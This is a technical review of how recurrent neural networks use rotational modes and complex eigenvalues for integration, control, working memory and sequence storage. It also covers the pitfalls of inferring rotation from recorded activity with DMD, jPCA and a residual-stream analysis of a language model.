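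The vanilla networks stored the input in a single mode with a real eigenvalue near 1. The input arrived along the mode's left eigenvector, and the network held it along the right one. Each step multiplies the stored input by the eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue has to be very close to 1. At 0.99, 74% of an input remains after 30 steps, but at 0.9 only 4% does. A complex pair with a modulus near 1 would also preserve the input but would rotate it at each step, as happens in some networks that store sequences.

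To count the modes needed for integration, the experimenters gave the linear model at each fixed point an input of size 1, for which a perfect integrator returns 1. They deleted the modes one by one, starting with the smallest eigenvalue, and recomputed the output each time. The vanilla networks' linear models could integrate with only the last remaining mode. The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the integration over those modes.

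The equations of the UGRNN suggest why. Each unit's new value is

(gate) × (old value) + (1 − gate) × (new candidate)

so a gate close to 1 preserves the unit's value without help from the other units. A network with many such gates has many slow modes.

Even with every mode included, the linear models did not return exactly 1, and the error varied with the architecture. This error comes from higher-order terms, which the linear models omit. A more basic limitation is that the test deletes modes only from the linear model, not from the trained network. It therefore shows which modes the linear approximation needs, but not how the network would behave without them.

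### Oscillations that involve the environment

When a network controls something, its outputs affect its later inputs, and an oscillation can arise in the loop. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained networks of 100 units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. Each network received the mass's position but not its velocity, and output the force on the mass.

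The analysis replaces tanh with a linear function and combines the state of the mass and the state of the network into one vector. A single matrix P then advances the whole system by one step. The blocks of P describe the mass, the network's effect on the mass, the mass's effect on the network, and the recurrent weights.

Early in training, the recurrent weights are small and hardly change, so Ger and Barak set them to zero. The network then applies a force of −k times the position, and each step maps

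position → position + velocity
velocity → velocity − k × position

This map has the rows (1, 1) and (−k, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 ± i√k. For k = 0.04 they are 1 ± 0.2i, with an angle of 11.3 degrees and a modulus of 1.02. The mass therefore oscillates around the target with a period of about 32 steps, swinging a little further each time. The recurrent matrix is zero and has no complex eigenvalues. The oscillation comes from the network and the mass together, so an analysis of the recurrent weights alone would miss it.

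To stop the swings from growing, the network must compute velocity from successive positions, which requires recurrent weights. Its performance hardly improves until the modulus of P's dominant eigenvalue pair falls below 1. Even after training, only one eigenvalue of the recurrent weights lies outside a cluster near zero. That eigenvalue must be real, since a complex one would come with its conjugate, so P's dominant pair still has no counterpart in the weights.

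Short training episodes increased the imaginary part of this eigenvalue pair, which improves control over the next few steps but makes the oscillations grow in the long run. Long episodes reduced the imaginary part, moving the pair towards stability.

The recurrent weights can contain the oscillation when training takes place outside the loop. Ger and Barak reproduced an earlier result in which a linear network learned to imitate another network's responses to random inputs. Two of its recurrent eigenvalues left the random cluster and settled on the complex pair needed to produce those responses. The recurrent spectrum also changed in a harder control task, as the network learned each new frequency of a target that moved at several frequencies. For a controller, it is therefore safer to compute the eigenvalues of the whole loop.

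### Why the weights alone can mislead

A similar error is possible without an environment, because the recurrent weights are not the Jacobian. In the sine-wave task, one set of weights produces every frequency, so the eigenvalues of those weights do not determine which frequency the network is producing. The constant input sets the frequency by moving the fixed point, which changes the slope of each unit's activation function and therefore the Jacobian.

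A network of two tanh units shows how large the effect can be. Let its recurrent weights have the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), with eigenvalues 1 ± 0.5i. In the Jacobian, each unit's slope multiplies its row of weights. The slope is 1 when the unit's activity is zero and falls towards 0 as the unit saturates. Suitable constant inputs can produce any of these cases at a fixed point:

| Slopes of the two units | Eigenvalues of the Jacobian | Turn per step | Factor per step |
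|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 ± 0.5i | 26.6° | 1.12 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 ± 0.4i | 26.6° | 0.89 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 18.4° | 0.79 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.87 and 0.43 | none | no single factor |

The slopes of the units' activation functions change how fast a mode grows or decays and, if they differ between units, its frequency too. If one unit is close enough to saturation, the rotation disappears. The weights are even less informative in gated networks, because the gates have their own weights and the Jacobian depends on all of them. An LSTM's state includes a separate memory value for each unit, so its Jacobian has twice as many rows as the network has units.

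In the common case of a tanh network with no input and no constant term, the Jacobian at zero activity is the weight matrix. Jarne (2020), in *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, used this case to study networks of 50 units that had learned logical operations on input pulses. The tasks require a constant high or low output, never an oscillation. Yet more than 70% of the AND and XOR networks had at least three eigenvalues outside the unit circle, usually one real eigenvalue and one complex pair. The real eigenvalue was usually associated with a steady high output, and the pair with a low output during which the units kept oscillating but the output weights cancelled their contributions. The frequency of these oscillations rose with the pair's angle.

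In the linear model at zero, these modes would grow without limit. In the actual networks, tanh stops the growth and leaves a steady state or a lasting oscillation.

About 10% of the networks had only real eigenvalues outside the unit circle, so the tasks do not require rotation. The OR task needs only one real eigenvalue outside the circle, and networks initialized with normally distributed weights usually had only that one. Networks initialized with random orthogonal matrices mostly had a complex pair outside the circle as well. All the eigenvalues of an orthogonal matrix lie on the unit circle, so a small change during training can push a pair out. The input pulses generally excited only the real mode, so the extra pair was probably a by-product of the initial weights.

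Constraints on the weights can remove the oscillations. Jarne and Caruso (2022), in *Effect in the spectra of eigenvalues and dynamics of RNNs*, repeated the AND, OR and XOR tasks with a rule borrowed from biology that all of a unit's outgoing weights must have the same sign. The networks still learned the tasks, but their units no longer oscillated, and most of their eigenvalues lay within a smaller circle.

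## What does rotation do in recurrent networks that store information?

Networks trained on memory tasks often rotate their state, even though remembering, unlike producing a sine wave, does not require it. Rotation keeps changing the stored pattern, so whatever reads it must allow for the time that has passed. Noise is one reason networks rotate despite this drawback, and the need to keep several items in order is another.

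### One stimulus, stored under noise

Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, looked for the best linear network for a simple memory task. One of two stimuli arrives as a brief pulse. After a delay, a decoder has to tell from the network's state which of the two it was. Random noise enters every neuron throughout, including before the stimulus, and the state x follows

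dx/dt = A x + stimulus + noise

Training adjusts A to raise the signal-to-noise ratio at the end of the delay,

SNR = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

where d is the difference between the average states that the two stimuli produce, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise in the state. With an SNR of 4, the best possible decoder is right 84% of the time.

A network of two neurons went through three stages during training. It first became a line attractor, with one slowly decaying mode that held the stimulus. Next it became a feedforward network, in which one mode drives the other without feedback. Finally its two real eigenvalues became a conjugate pair, and the state began to rotate. A random 2 by 2 matrix has a complex pair 29% of the time, but all the starting matrices had real eigenvalues, so training created the pair.

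The attractor does badly because it cannot tell old noise from the signal. For a single mode with time constant τ, the SNR after a delay t is

(2/τ) e^(−2t/τ)

times the SNR of the input. A small τ loses the signal, while a large τ accumulates noise from before and after the stimulus. The best compromise is τ = 2t, which gives 0.37/t, so doubling the delay halves the SNR.

Ritter and Chadwick also derive the SNR for a rotating pair. It depends heavily on the shape of the orbit. If the orbit is a circle, the result is the same as for the single mode, whatever the frequency. If the orbit is a very elongated ellipse and the stimulus enters along its short axis, the SNR simplifies to

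4c e^(−2ct) (1 + 2c²s² − 2cs cos bt), with s = sin(bt)/b

where c is the rate of decay and b the rate of turning. Choosing the best c and b gives the last row of the table.

| Two-neuron network | Best SNR after a delay t, relative to the input |
|---|---|
| Line attractor | 0.37/t |
| Circular rotation | 0.37/t |
| Feedforward | 0.77/t |
| Elliptical rotation | 1.02/t |

At the optimum, the state turns by about 110 degrees during the delay, taking the signal past the long axis of the ellipse. Much of the noise enters later and turns less, so it lies in a different direction and the decoder can discount it. Circular rotation doesn't have this advantage, because noise that is equally strong in all directions stays that way as it turns.

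Most of the improvement over the attractor therefore comes from non-normality. The feedforward network, which has real eigenvalues, doubles the attractor's SNR, and rotation adds about a third more. As b approaches zero, s approaches t and the formula above becomes the one for the feedforward network. The values in the last two rows are limits, which a network approaches only as its coupling or the elongation of its orbit grows without bound. In training, the elongation kept growing slowly, with hardly any further gain in SNR.

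### Cascades through many planes

In larger networks, every eigenvalue of the optimised matrix was complex, so a network of N neurons had N/2 planes of rotation. A random 10 by 10 matrix, by contrast, has about three real eigenvalues on average. Ritter and Chadwick put the matrices into real Schur form, which separates the planes from the one-way couplings between them. In these coordinates, the stimulus enters a single mode, and activity then passes from one plane to the next.

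The cascade helps the network approximate the filter that the task requires. Ideally, the network and its readout would together form a delay filter, whose weights on past inputs peak sharply at the time of the stimulus and are zero elsewhere. An attractor can only weight past inputs equally or by a decaying exponential, and a feedforward chain gives a broad hump of weights. A sum of damped oscillations can give a sharper peak because the oscillations can reinforce each other at one moment and cancel at others, and the peak can be made sharper by adding more planes.

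The designs also differ in energy use, which Ritter and Chadwick define as the squared length of the response summed over time. In a chain, new noise enters at every stage, so the signal has to grow from stage to stage to stay above it, and the energy rises exponentially with the number of neurons. An attractor's energy does not depend on the number of neurons. The optimised networks used less energy as they grew, probably because their sharp peak comes from cancellation and needs less amplification. The preprint does not explain this decrease, as one of its reviewers pointed out.

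The size of the advantage depends on the task. In a test with ten neurons and no noise before the stimulus, the chain and the optimised network both came close to the highest SNR possible for any network, so they differed mainly in energy. With noise before the stimulus, the optimised networks also had a higher SNR than the chain. They also did better than the Legendre Memory Unit, a hand-designed network that stores its recent input in a similar set of rotating planes.

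Rotation also appeared without the energy penalty, when ordinary backpropagation on squared error replaced the special training method, and when training rewarded accuracy over the whole delay with one fixed decoder. The one exception was when the stimulus lasted right up to the decision and no noise came before the stimulus. The best network was then a line attractor, because all of the input was useful and the network had nothing to discard.

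Noise matters here partly because it separates networks that would otherwise be equally good. If A carries the state forward, u feeds the input in and v reads the output, the noiseless output depends only on vᵀ e^(At) u. For any invertible matrix T, replacing A with T⁻¹AT, u with T⁻¹u and v with Tᵀv gives another network with exactly the same output. All these networks have the same eigenvalues, but A is normal in some and not in others. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows for a simpler task, leaky integration, that noise removes this equivalence and favours particular directions. Rotation can also arise in other ways. A reviewer of Ritter and Chadwick's preprint cites a study by Sharma, Proca and colleagues in which linear networks learned a rotating solution to a similar task without noisy inputs or an energy penalty.

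### Recordings from monkeys

Ritter and Chadwick compared their networks with published recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. A spot appeared for 50 milliseconds at one of eight locations, and after 1.4 to 1.6 seconds the monkey had to look where the spot had been. The optimised four-neuron network stored the location of a stimulus on a circle in two perpendicular planes, one for each coordinate.

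To look for something similar in the recordings, they modelled each neuron's activity as

w₁(t) f(θ) + w₂(t) g(θ) + w₀(t)

where θ is the location. The functions f and g are common to all neurons, and each neuron has its own time courses w. This model explained 73% of the variance in the neurons' average responses, averaged over 25 recording sessions. In a session with 586 neurons, the time courses traced curved paths that resembled those of the rotating network. The plane that encoded the location early in the delay was nearly perpendicular to the plane that encoded it late in the delay. Pure attractor and feedforward models did not reproduce this change.

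An earlier model, in which a feedforward stage loads an attractor, did reproduce it. Ritter and Chadwick reject that model because its paths have fewer dimensions and a different shape. One reviewer asked for a measure to distinguish the two models across sessions, since the comparison seemed to rely on judging the curves by eye. The fitted model has no matrix that maps activity from one moment to the next, so the analysis gives no eigenvalues for the brain data.

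The journal *eLife* published the preprint with its reviews in July 2026. The editors call the study useful but its evidence incomplete, because it trains and analyses only linear networks on specific tasks and makes limited comparisons with other prominent models. The most serious omission is the point attractor, a resting state that pulls the network back after a disturbance and so corrects small errors. Many models of memory are non-linear and have a separate point attractor for each stimulus, but a linear network cannot have more than one.

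Ritter and Chadwick's best answer is their upper limit on SNR, which also holds for non-linear networks. Point attractors receiving the same noisy input could not be much more accurate than a linear network already near that limit. They might match its accuracy using less energy, but the preprint does not test this. Another reviewer objected that the preprint never defines "rotational" and that feedforward and rotating networks lie on a continuum. The formula for two neurons supports this objection. The finding is better stated as a preference for strongly non-normal matrices whose eigenvalues are also complex.

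### A list of items that moves along

Storing a list is a different problem because the network has to keep the items apart and produce them in order. Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023), in *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a mechanism and looked for it in trained networks. Their networks receive eight vectors, one per step, each with eight entries of 1 or −1. The input then stops, and the network has to keep producing vectors, each a fixed linear function f of the previous eight. In the repeat-copy task, f returns the oldest of the eight, so the list repeats forever.

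In the proposed mechanism, the state has eight slots, each an eight-dimensional subspace. At every step, the recurrent matrix moves the contents of slot 8 to slot 7, slot 7 to slot 6, and so on down to slot 1. It also computes f from all the slots and puts the result in slot 8, where the output weights read it.

For repeat copy, this is the weekday shift again, with eight places and eight copies running side by side. Its 64 eigenvalues satisfy λ⁸ = 1:

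| Eigenvalues | Number | Turns completed in eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| at ±45° | 8 pairs | 1 |
| at ±90° | 8 pairs | 2 |
| at ±135° | 8 pairs | 3 |
| −1 | 8 | 4 |

All the eigenvalues lie on the unit circle, so the stored list neither fades nor grows. After eight steps, every mode has made a whole number of turns and the list is back where it started.

Every item is spread across the modes at every angle, just as Monday contained an equal amount of each weekday mode, so the planes do not correspond to items. Because eight pairs have the same eigenvalues at each angle, only the 16-dimensional subspace for that angle is well defined, not the individual planes within it. The slots give a much more readable description of the same matrix.

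The slots need not be perpendicular to one another, so each basis vector of a slot has a matching vector used to read its coefficient. The two are related in the same way as a right eigenvector and its matching left eigenvector.

We can learn little about the storage itself from the eigenvalues. If f, the rule for continuing the list, always returned zero, the items would still move from slot to slot and the state would still hold the last eight vectors exactly, but every eigenvalue of the matrix would be zero. The rule f puts the eigenvalues on the unit circle and sets their angles. If f returned the oldest item with its signs flipped, the eigenvalues would satisfy λ⁸ = −1 and lie at ±22.5, ±67.5, ±112.5 and ±157.5 degrees, although the network would store the items in the same way.

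### Do trained networks use this mechanism?

*Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024) describes the moving items as waves that travel through the slots. It reports results for four choices of f, with networks of 64 and 128 units and 20 random seeds. Wherever the trained matrix had as many relevant eigenvalues as the theory predicts, the average error in their angles ranged from 0.0005 radians, for repeat copy in networks of 128 units, to 0.0152 radians, which is less than one degree. A random matrix spreads its eigenvalues almost evenly over all angles, so it would not put eight of them at each of eight angles with such precision.

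The comparison uses only the angles. Karuvally and his co-authors ignore the moduli on the grounds that tanh stops any mode with a modulus above 1 from growing indefinitely. They treat modes with a modulus below 1 as transient and leave them out.

Matching eigenvalues are not enough to establish the mechanism, because a change of coordinates can turn any diagonalisable matrix into any other with the same eigenvalues. Stronger evidence comes from deriving the slots from the network's own weights. The output weights define slot 8, and repeatedly multiplying that slot by the recurrent matrix gives the others. The activity of a network trained on repeat copy has no visible pattern in the original coordinates, but in the slot coordinates the input vectors appear and move along one slot per step. The weight matrix also shows the expected shift in these coordinates.

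Karuvally and colleagues warn that, with this method, small errors in computing the matching read vectors can hide the pattern even when the eigenvalues agree with the theory. The mechanism also needs enough dimensions. Repeat copy requires 64, and networks with exactly 64 units solved it with 97% accuracy but did not show the predicted spectrum. Their explanation is that these networks compressed the items into fewer dimensions. With few spare dimensions or a strong penalty on large weights, networks can also store items in a non-linear way, which this analysis does not cover.

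*Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) introduces a recurrent network designed to carry waves and finds that it does better on memory tasks than a similar network without waves.

### The same eigenvalues with different behaviour

To test whether a network's eigenvalues determine what it does, Dräger took trained tanh networks and set groups of couplings in the real Schur form of the recurrent matrix to zero. This leaves the diagonal blocks unchanged, and therefore all the eigenvalues, so it would be harmless if the eigenvalues determined what the network does. The input and output weights also stay the same, so the test shows whether the original network still works, not whether a new decoder could recover the information.

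In Dräger's copy task, which resembles repeat copy, the network has to replay eight vectors of eight entries each. The score is the share of correct signs over the 128 vectors that follow the input, so guessing gives 0.5. Blocks with moduli of at least 90% of the largest form the leading group, and the rest form a weaker group. In a 72-unit network that started from an orthogonal matrix, the leading group had 64 dimensions, exactly the number needed to store the eight vectors.

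| Couplings set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 1.00 |
| within the weaker group | 1.00 |
| within the leading group | 0.88 |
| from the weaker group to the leading group | 0.64 |
| all three | 0.62 |

The 0.64 is easiest to understand through read and write planes. In the linear description, removing the couplings from the weaker group to the leading group changes the leading modes' read planes, which no longer tilt towards the weaker group, but leaves their eigenvalues and write planes unchanged. The same input therefore excites the leading modes by different amounts and with different phases, while the output weights are still fitted to the old ones. (The weaker modes' write planes change too, but these modes fade faster.) A list of eigenvalues would not distinguish the network that replays perfectly from the one that is not far above guessing.

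The task does not require these couplings. Dräger trained a second network whose construction left it with almost none. This network also scored 1.00, and removing its small remaining couplings did not change the score. The couplings matter in the first network because training fitted its input and output weights to them.

Three further tasks, flip-flop, sine generation and context-dependent integration, gave different results. In the flip-flop task, the network has three outputs, and each must hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. The other two tasks resemble the sine-wave and running-total tasks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues. Dräger trained three networks of 64 units on each task and measured the squared error divided by the variance of the target. A network that always output the average target would score 1.

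| Task | Error of the intact network | Increase without couplings within the weaker group | Increase without couplings from weaker to leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Sine generation | 0.004 | 2.08 | 1.73 |
| Context-dependent integration | 0.010 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

The couplings within the weaker group, which the copy task did not need, are thus essential for producing a sine wave. The damaged networks must still have been producing some output, because their error of about 2 is worse than the 1 that a flat output at the average would score. A sine wave with the right amplitude and an unrelated phase would score about 2, but the error alone is not enough to tell whether the phase, frequency or size was wrong.

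Part of the damage may reflect how much coupling each edit removed. In the sine networks, removing the couplings from the weaker group to the leading one did slightly less total damage than removing those within the weaker group, but more damage relative to the amount removed (21.1 against 12.3).

The sine result is also weaker evidence about eigenvalues than the copy result. The edit preserves the eigenvalues of the recurrent matrix but can change those of the Jacobian at the fixed point, which were the ones that tracked the target frequency in the large study of sine-wave networks. In the copy task, the network replays without input, so the Jacobian at zero activity equals the recurrent matrix, and the edit preserves its eigenvalues too. The edit may still change the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the larger activity levels the network reaches during replay.

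Networks can also solve the same task with different dynamics. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained with a penalty for resembling the usual solution. On context-dependent integration, the usual network had modes at its fixed points that neither grew nor decayed, while the penalised networks lacked such modes and oscillated. On the flip-flop task, penalised networks held their memories without settling at fixed points.

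Dräger's experiments are small, covering only one-layer tanh networks with no gates, a narrow range of sizes and low-dimensional tasks. The copy results come from two networks chosen as representative, and the others from three seeds per task. Moving the cutoff between the groups to 85% or 95% did not change the copy results. A more basic uncertainty is that a network trained on a simple task may use only a few directions of its state, so removing a coupling could be harmless just because the activity never passes through it. Dräger did not measure how much the removed couplings overlap with the directions the activity uses.

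## Can rotation be detected from activations alone?

Researchers can record a brain's activity, but they have no weight matrix to analyse. Even when an artificial network's weights are available, recorded activity is useful because it shows which directions the network uses, which the weights alone do not. Several methods therefore take a series of recorded states and estimate a matrix that could have produced them. These methods find rotating patterns easily, but it is much harder to tell whether the underlying system has a rotational mode and which inputs would excite it.

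### Fitting a map to recorded states

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) comes from the study of fluid flows. Put the recorded states in the columns of a matrix X, and the states one step later, in the same order, in the columns of Y. Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, define the fitted map as

A = Y X⁺

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which stands in for the inverse when X has none. This A makes the squared error between A X and Y as small as possible. If several matrices do equally well, it is the one with the smallest sum of squared entries. The moduli and angles of its eigenvalues then give rates of growth and frequencies, as for any other matrix.

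DMD can miss an obvious oscillation. Tu et al. give the example of a standing wave, z_k = cos(kθ) q, in which the state moves back and forth along a fixed vector q. Because all the data lie on a line, the fit has a single eigenvalue, which must be real. When the data cover whole cycles, this eigenvalue equals cos θ. A wave that advances 30 degrees per step therefore gives 0.87, which looks like a decay of 13% per step. Stacking each state on top of the next one and fitting the longer vectors fixes this. Since z_(k+2) = 2 cos θ z_(k+1) − z_k, the stacked data follow a linear rule exactly, and the fit returns the correct pair, 0.87 ± 0.5i.

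The opposite error, finding rotations that are not there, is easy to produce with a common preprocessing step. Take the seven weekday vectors again, but let the map send Sunday to zero instead of Monday. This is a chain with no feedback, and all its eigenvalues are zero. DMD recovers it exactly from one run, Monday to Sunday. Now subtract the average of the seven states from each of them first. The centred states add up to zero, so the centred Sunday is minus the sum of the other six. The fitted map sends each centred day to the next, and because it is linear, it must send the centred Sunday to

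−(Tuesday + Wednesday + … + Sunday) = Monday

with all days centred. The fit is now the full cyclic shift, with three conjugate pairs of modulus 1, and it predicts that the week will repeat forever.

Centring has the same effect on any short series in a space of many dimensions, not just the weekdays, provided that the centred states satisfy no linear relation other than summing to zero. For 64 successive states of a language model's residual stream on one prompt, the fit would return 63 eigenvalues on the unit circle, spaced 5.6 degrees apart, whatever the model had computed. Even without centring, a least-squares fit with more dimensions than samples is overly sensitive to details of the data, as *Data-driven modeling of the chaotic thermal convection in an annular thermosyphon* (2019) warns. Pooling runs helps, and X and Y can combine many of them because DMD needs only pairs of states,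 not one unbroken series. Tu and colleagues combined five runs of a wind-wake experiment and found a fourth frequency that did not show up in a single run.

### A fit that can only rotate

Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, introduced a more restrictive fit called jPCA. They recorded from the motor cortex of four monkeys making 27 to 108 kinds of reach, and averaged each neuron's firing rate over repetitions. At every moment they subtracted the neuron's average over all the reaches, then reduced the data to six principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most). With x as the six-dimensional state and ẋ as its rate of change, they fitted

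ẋ = M x, with M = −Mᵀ

jPCA fits an antisymmetric matrix M, which has only imaginary or zero eigenvalues, so the fitted dynamics cannot grow or decay. The plane to plot is the one for the eigenvalue pair with the largest magnitude.

In two dimensions the fitted rate of turning has a simple formula. If the state is (x, y), it is the sum of xẏ − yẋ over the data, divided by the sum of x² + y². Three trajectories with known matrices show how to read the result:

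| Trajectory | True eigenvalues | Eigenvalues from jPCA | Squared velocity explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | ±2i | ±2i | 100% |
| Ellipse, twice as wide as high | ±2i | ±1.6i | 64% |
| Decay in two stages, no rotation | −1 and −2 | ±0.39i | 7% |

The third trajectory comes from the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2), started at (0, 1). jPCA can fit only rotations, so it finds one here, and the eigenvalues mean little without the quality of the fit. But a poor fit does not rule out a rotational mode, as the ellipse shows. An unconstrained matrix would explain 100% in all three cases.

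Churchland and colleagues made this comparison and found that the antisymmetric fit was nearly as good as the unconstrained one for the neural data, but much worse for simulated neurons tuned to hand velocity. In the neural data, the best plane held 28% of the variance on average, and the state rotated the same way for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The reaches were not rhythmic, and each rotation lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles.

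### Sequences, smoothness and surrogate data

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, reanalysed one of these data sets and found that the 218 neurons peaked in roughly the same order for every reach. They then simulated 218 neurons that shared only such an order with motor cortex. Each neuron produced a single bump of activity slightly later than the neuron before it, with a random height for each of 108 conditions. jPCA returned circles when half of the conditions started 150 milliseconds later than the rest, but not when all the neurons responded at once.

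Sequential activity is enough to produce rotation in the activations because neurons that peak at different times have the phase lags that a rotation needs. The weekday chain is an extreme case. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports strong jPCA rotations in a trained recurrent network and also interprets them as a by-product of sequential activity.

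Two of the other objections from Lebedev and colleagues are weaker. The first is that ordinary regression could also turn the recordings into a figure of eight, even for reaches left out of the fit. But that regression had a target curve and could give every neuron its own weight, whereas jPCA has no target and only 15 free parameters in six dimensions. The second is that subtracting the average over reaches contradicts the equation ẋ = M x. This objection holds for a strongly non-linear system, but not for a linear one. If every reach in a linear system receives the same input u(t), so that ẋ = M x + u, the subtraction removes u and leaves ẋ = M x for the differences from the average.

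Smoothness can also produce apparent rotation, because any slowly varying data trace curves when projected onto a plane. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* (2016) limits jPCA to six components to avoid such spurious rotations. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024) describes how the controls developed. Churchland's group shuffled neurons' responses between conditions. Later work found that this shuffle failed to expose trivial rotations in simulated tuned neurons, and that it destroyed ordinary features of the data along with any rotation. Researchers then compared recordings with surrogate data, which are random data sets that keep the recording's correlations across time, neurons and conditions but are otherwise unstructured. Real recordings showed more dynamical structure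 than these surrogates.

That result addresses smoothness but not sequences. In a sequence, particular neurons are active at particular times, and surrogates that match the correlations across neurons and across time separately don't preserve this pairing. A travelling wave with no rotational mechanism should therefore pass the test too.

A comparison between brain areas gives better evidence that good fits are not automatic. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* (2018) fitted an unconstrained linear map to recordings from two monkeys. The map explained 84% and 76% of the variance in the rate of change in motor cortex, but only 22% and 52% in the supplementary motor area and 41% and 46% in the muscles, even though all of these signals are smooth.

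Even a real rotation need not originate in the brain area being recorded. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) shows that feedback from the limb could produce it, much as the network and the mass together produced the oscillation in Ger and Barak's control task.

### Why recordings miss the read plane

Tu et al. point out that the right eigenvectors of a DMD fit (for non-zero eigenvalues) lie in the span of Y, and the left eigenvectors in the span of X. The fitted read plane can therefore contain only directions that the recorded states occupied. If the true read plane extends beyond them, the fit omits that part with no indication that it is missing.

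The earlier 3 by 3 example, A (x, y, z) = (−y + 10z, x, 0), shows how much can go missing. After one step the third entry is zero, and it stays zero. An observer who starts recording then sees a perfect circle in the first two axes, and DMD returns

(x, y, z) → (−y, x, 0)

The fitted map has the correct eigenvalues, ±i, and the correct write plane. But its left eigenvector is (1, i, 0)/2 instead of (1, i, −10i)/2, which makes its read plane identical to the write plane. It therefore predicts that an input along the third axis has no effect, when a unit input there actually starts an oscillation of amplitude 10.

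More recording of the same kind would not help DMD recover A. DMD would recover A exactly if we set the state to (0, 0, 1), observed that it goes to (10, 0, 0), and added this pair to X and Y. In an artificial network, the experimenter can perturb the state in any direction or compute the Jacobian.

Natural variation along the missing axis can replace the perturbation only if there is enough of it. Suppose the third entry varies independently of the others with standard deviation s, and each step adds random noise with standard deviation σ. After N steps, the error in the estimated 10 is about σ/(s√N). With σ = 0.1 and s = 0.001, reducing the error to 1 takes 10,000 steps. Principal component analysis makes the problem worse because it discards such low-variance directions before the fit.

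### Variance and function

Small directions can affect a network's performance, as Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) found for weights in *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*. They trained tanh networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and on sine waves, then rebuilt each weight matrix from its largest singular directions. In two example networks, it took 88 and 86 directions to bring the error within four times that of the intact network. In the integration network, adding the 61st direction abruptly worsened performance because it slightly changed the dynamics near the start of the trial and sent the state to the wrong answer.

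They then ranked directions by how much removing a direction a from the outputs of the weight matrix W changes the next state. For unit activities r, the removal changes the recurrent input W r by the component a · W r, so the most important direction at any state is that of W r itself. Combining these directions over the states visited during the task gave a much shorter list, with 15 directions enough for integration and 29 for the sine wave. The method worked far less well with randomly chosen states. The useful directions were therefore those driven by the activity rather than those largest in the weights.

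The largest directions of the activity may not be enough. Fewer than ten dimensions held over 95% of the activity's variance in these networks, which suggests that some of the 15 or 29 necessary directions carry very little of that variance.

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives an example in which the largest rotation in a network's activity reveals little about its output. Networks of 512 units had to produce a clockwise or an anticlockwise circle, depending on a cue. If the output weights were small at the start of training, the two largest principal components showed the circle that the network was producing. If the output weights were large, those two components rotated the same way under both cues, even though the outputs turned in opposite directions, and almost none of the output could be reconstructed from them. But in the same network's first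 and fourth components, the rotations for the two cues had opposite directions. A jPCA plot can therefore show a consistent direction of rotation, as the one from motor cortex does, without explaining the output.

Perturbing the state distinguished the two kinds of direction. In the network with large output weights, perturbing the state along those weights strongly disturbed the output at first, but the original oscillation later returned.

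### Circles in a language model

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, looked for rotation in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the stream at the last token of Wikipedia passages, before each attention block and each feed-forward block, for a total of 64 successive states. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, they plotted the value against its rate of change from one state to the next. The curves looped, often spiralling outwards. They added up the changes in each curve's direction and found an average of 10.74 turns per coordinate, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers.

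A coordinate does not need a rotational mode to loop in such a plot. While a quantity rises, its rate of change is positive, so the point is in the upper half and moves right. While it falls, the point is in the lower half and moves left. Anything that rises and falls must therefore go round clockwise. The values 0, 1, 0, −1, repeated, have the rates 1, 0, −1, 0 (half the difference between the next value and the previous one), and the points

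(0, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, −1) → (−1, 0)

trace a clockwise loop. A share price or a daily temperature would do the same. For a smooth curve, one full turn corresponds to one maximum and one minimum, so 10.74 turns mean that a typical coordinate switched between rising and falling about 21 times. (The paper's formula counts clockwise turns as negative, so the 10.74 is presumably a magnitude.)

In a standing wave, the stream moves back and forth along a single vector q. Every coordinate with a non-zero entry in q circles in its own plot, even though the stream stays on one line. Layers that only add a multiple of q, positive in some layers and negative in others, produce this motion. Each layer's Jacobian is the identity, which has no complex eigenvalues.

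The paper doesn't say whether the rates were recomputed after the shuffle, and this affects what the shuffled control rules out. If each value kept its original rate and only the order of the points changed, the average turn over all orders is zero for any set of points, because reversing an order reverses the sign of every turn. In that case, the control shows that the real order produces a consistent direction of turning, which the argument about rising and falling already guarantees.

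If the rates are recomputed after shuffling, the shuffled values still rise and fall, and they still circle clockwise. A row of 64 independent, normally distributed random numbers makes about 15 turns on average, more than the language model's coordinates do. The reported value near zero therefore suggests that each point kept its rate from before the shuffle. *Increased Phase Cone Turnover in 80–250 Hz Bands*, a study of brain recordings in epilepsy, states that real and surrogate data should go through the same processing steps, including differentiation.

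A stricter control would also keep each coordinate's smoothness. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* does this for a different question, replacing each neuron's response with random signals with the same frequency content but scrambled phases. These surrogates would probably circle about as often as the original coordinates, since the number of turns depends mainly on how quickly a coordinate fluctuates.

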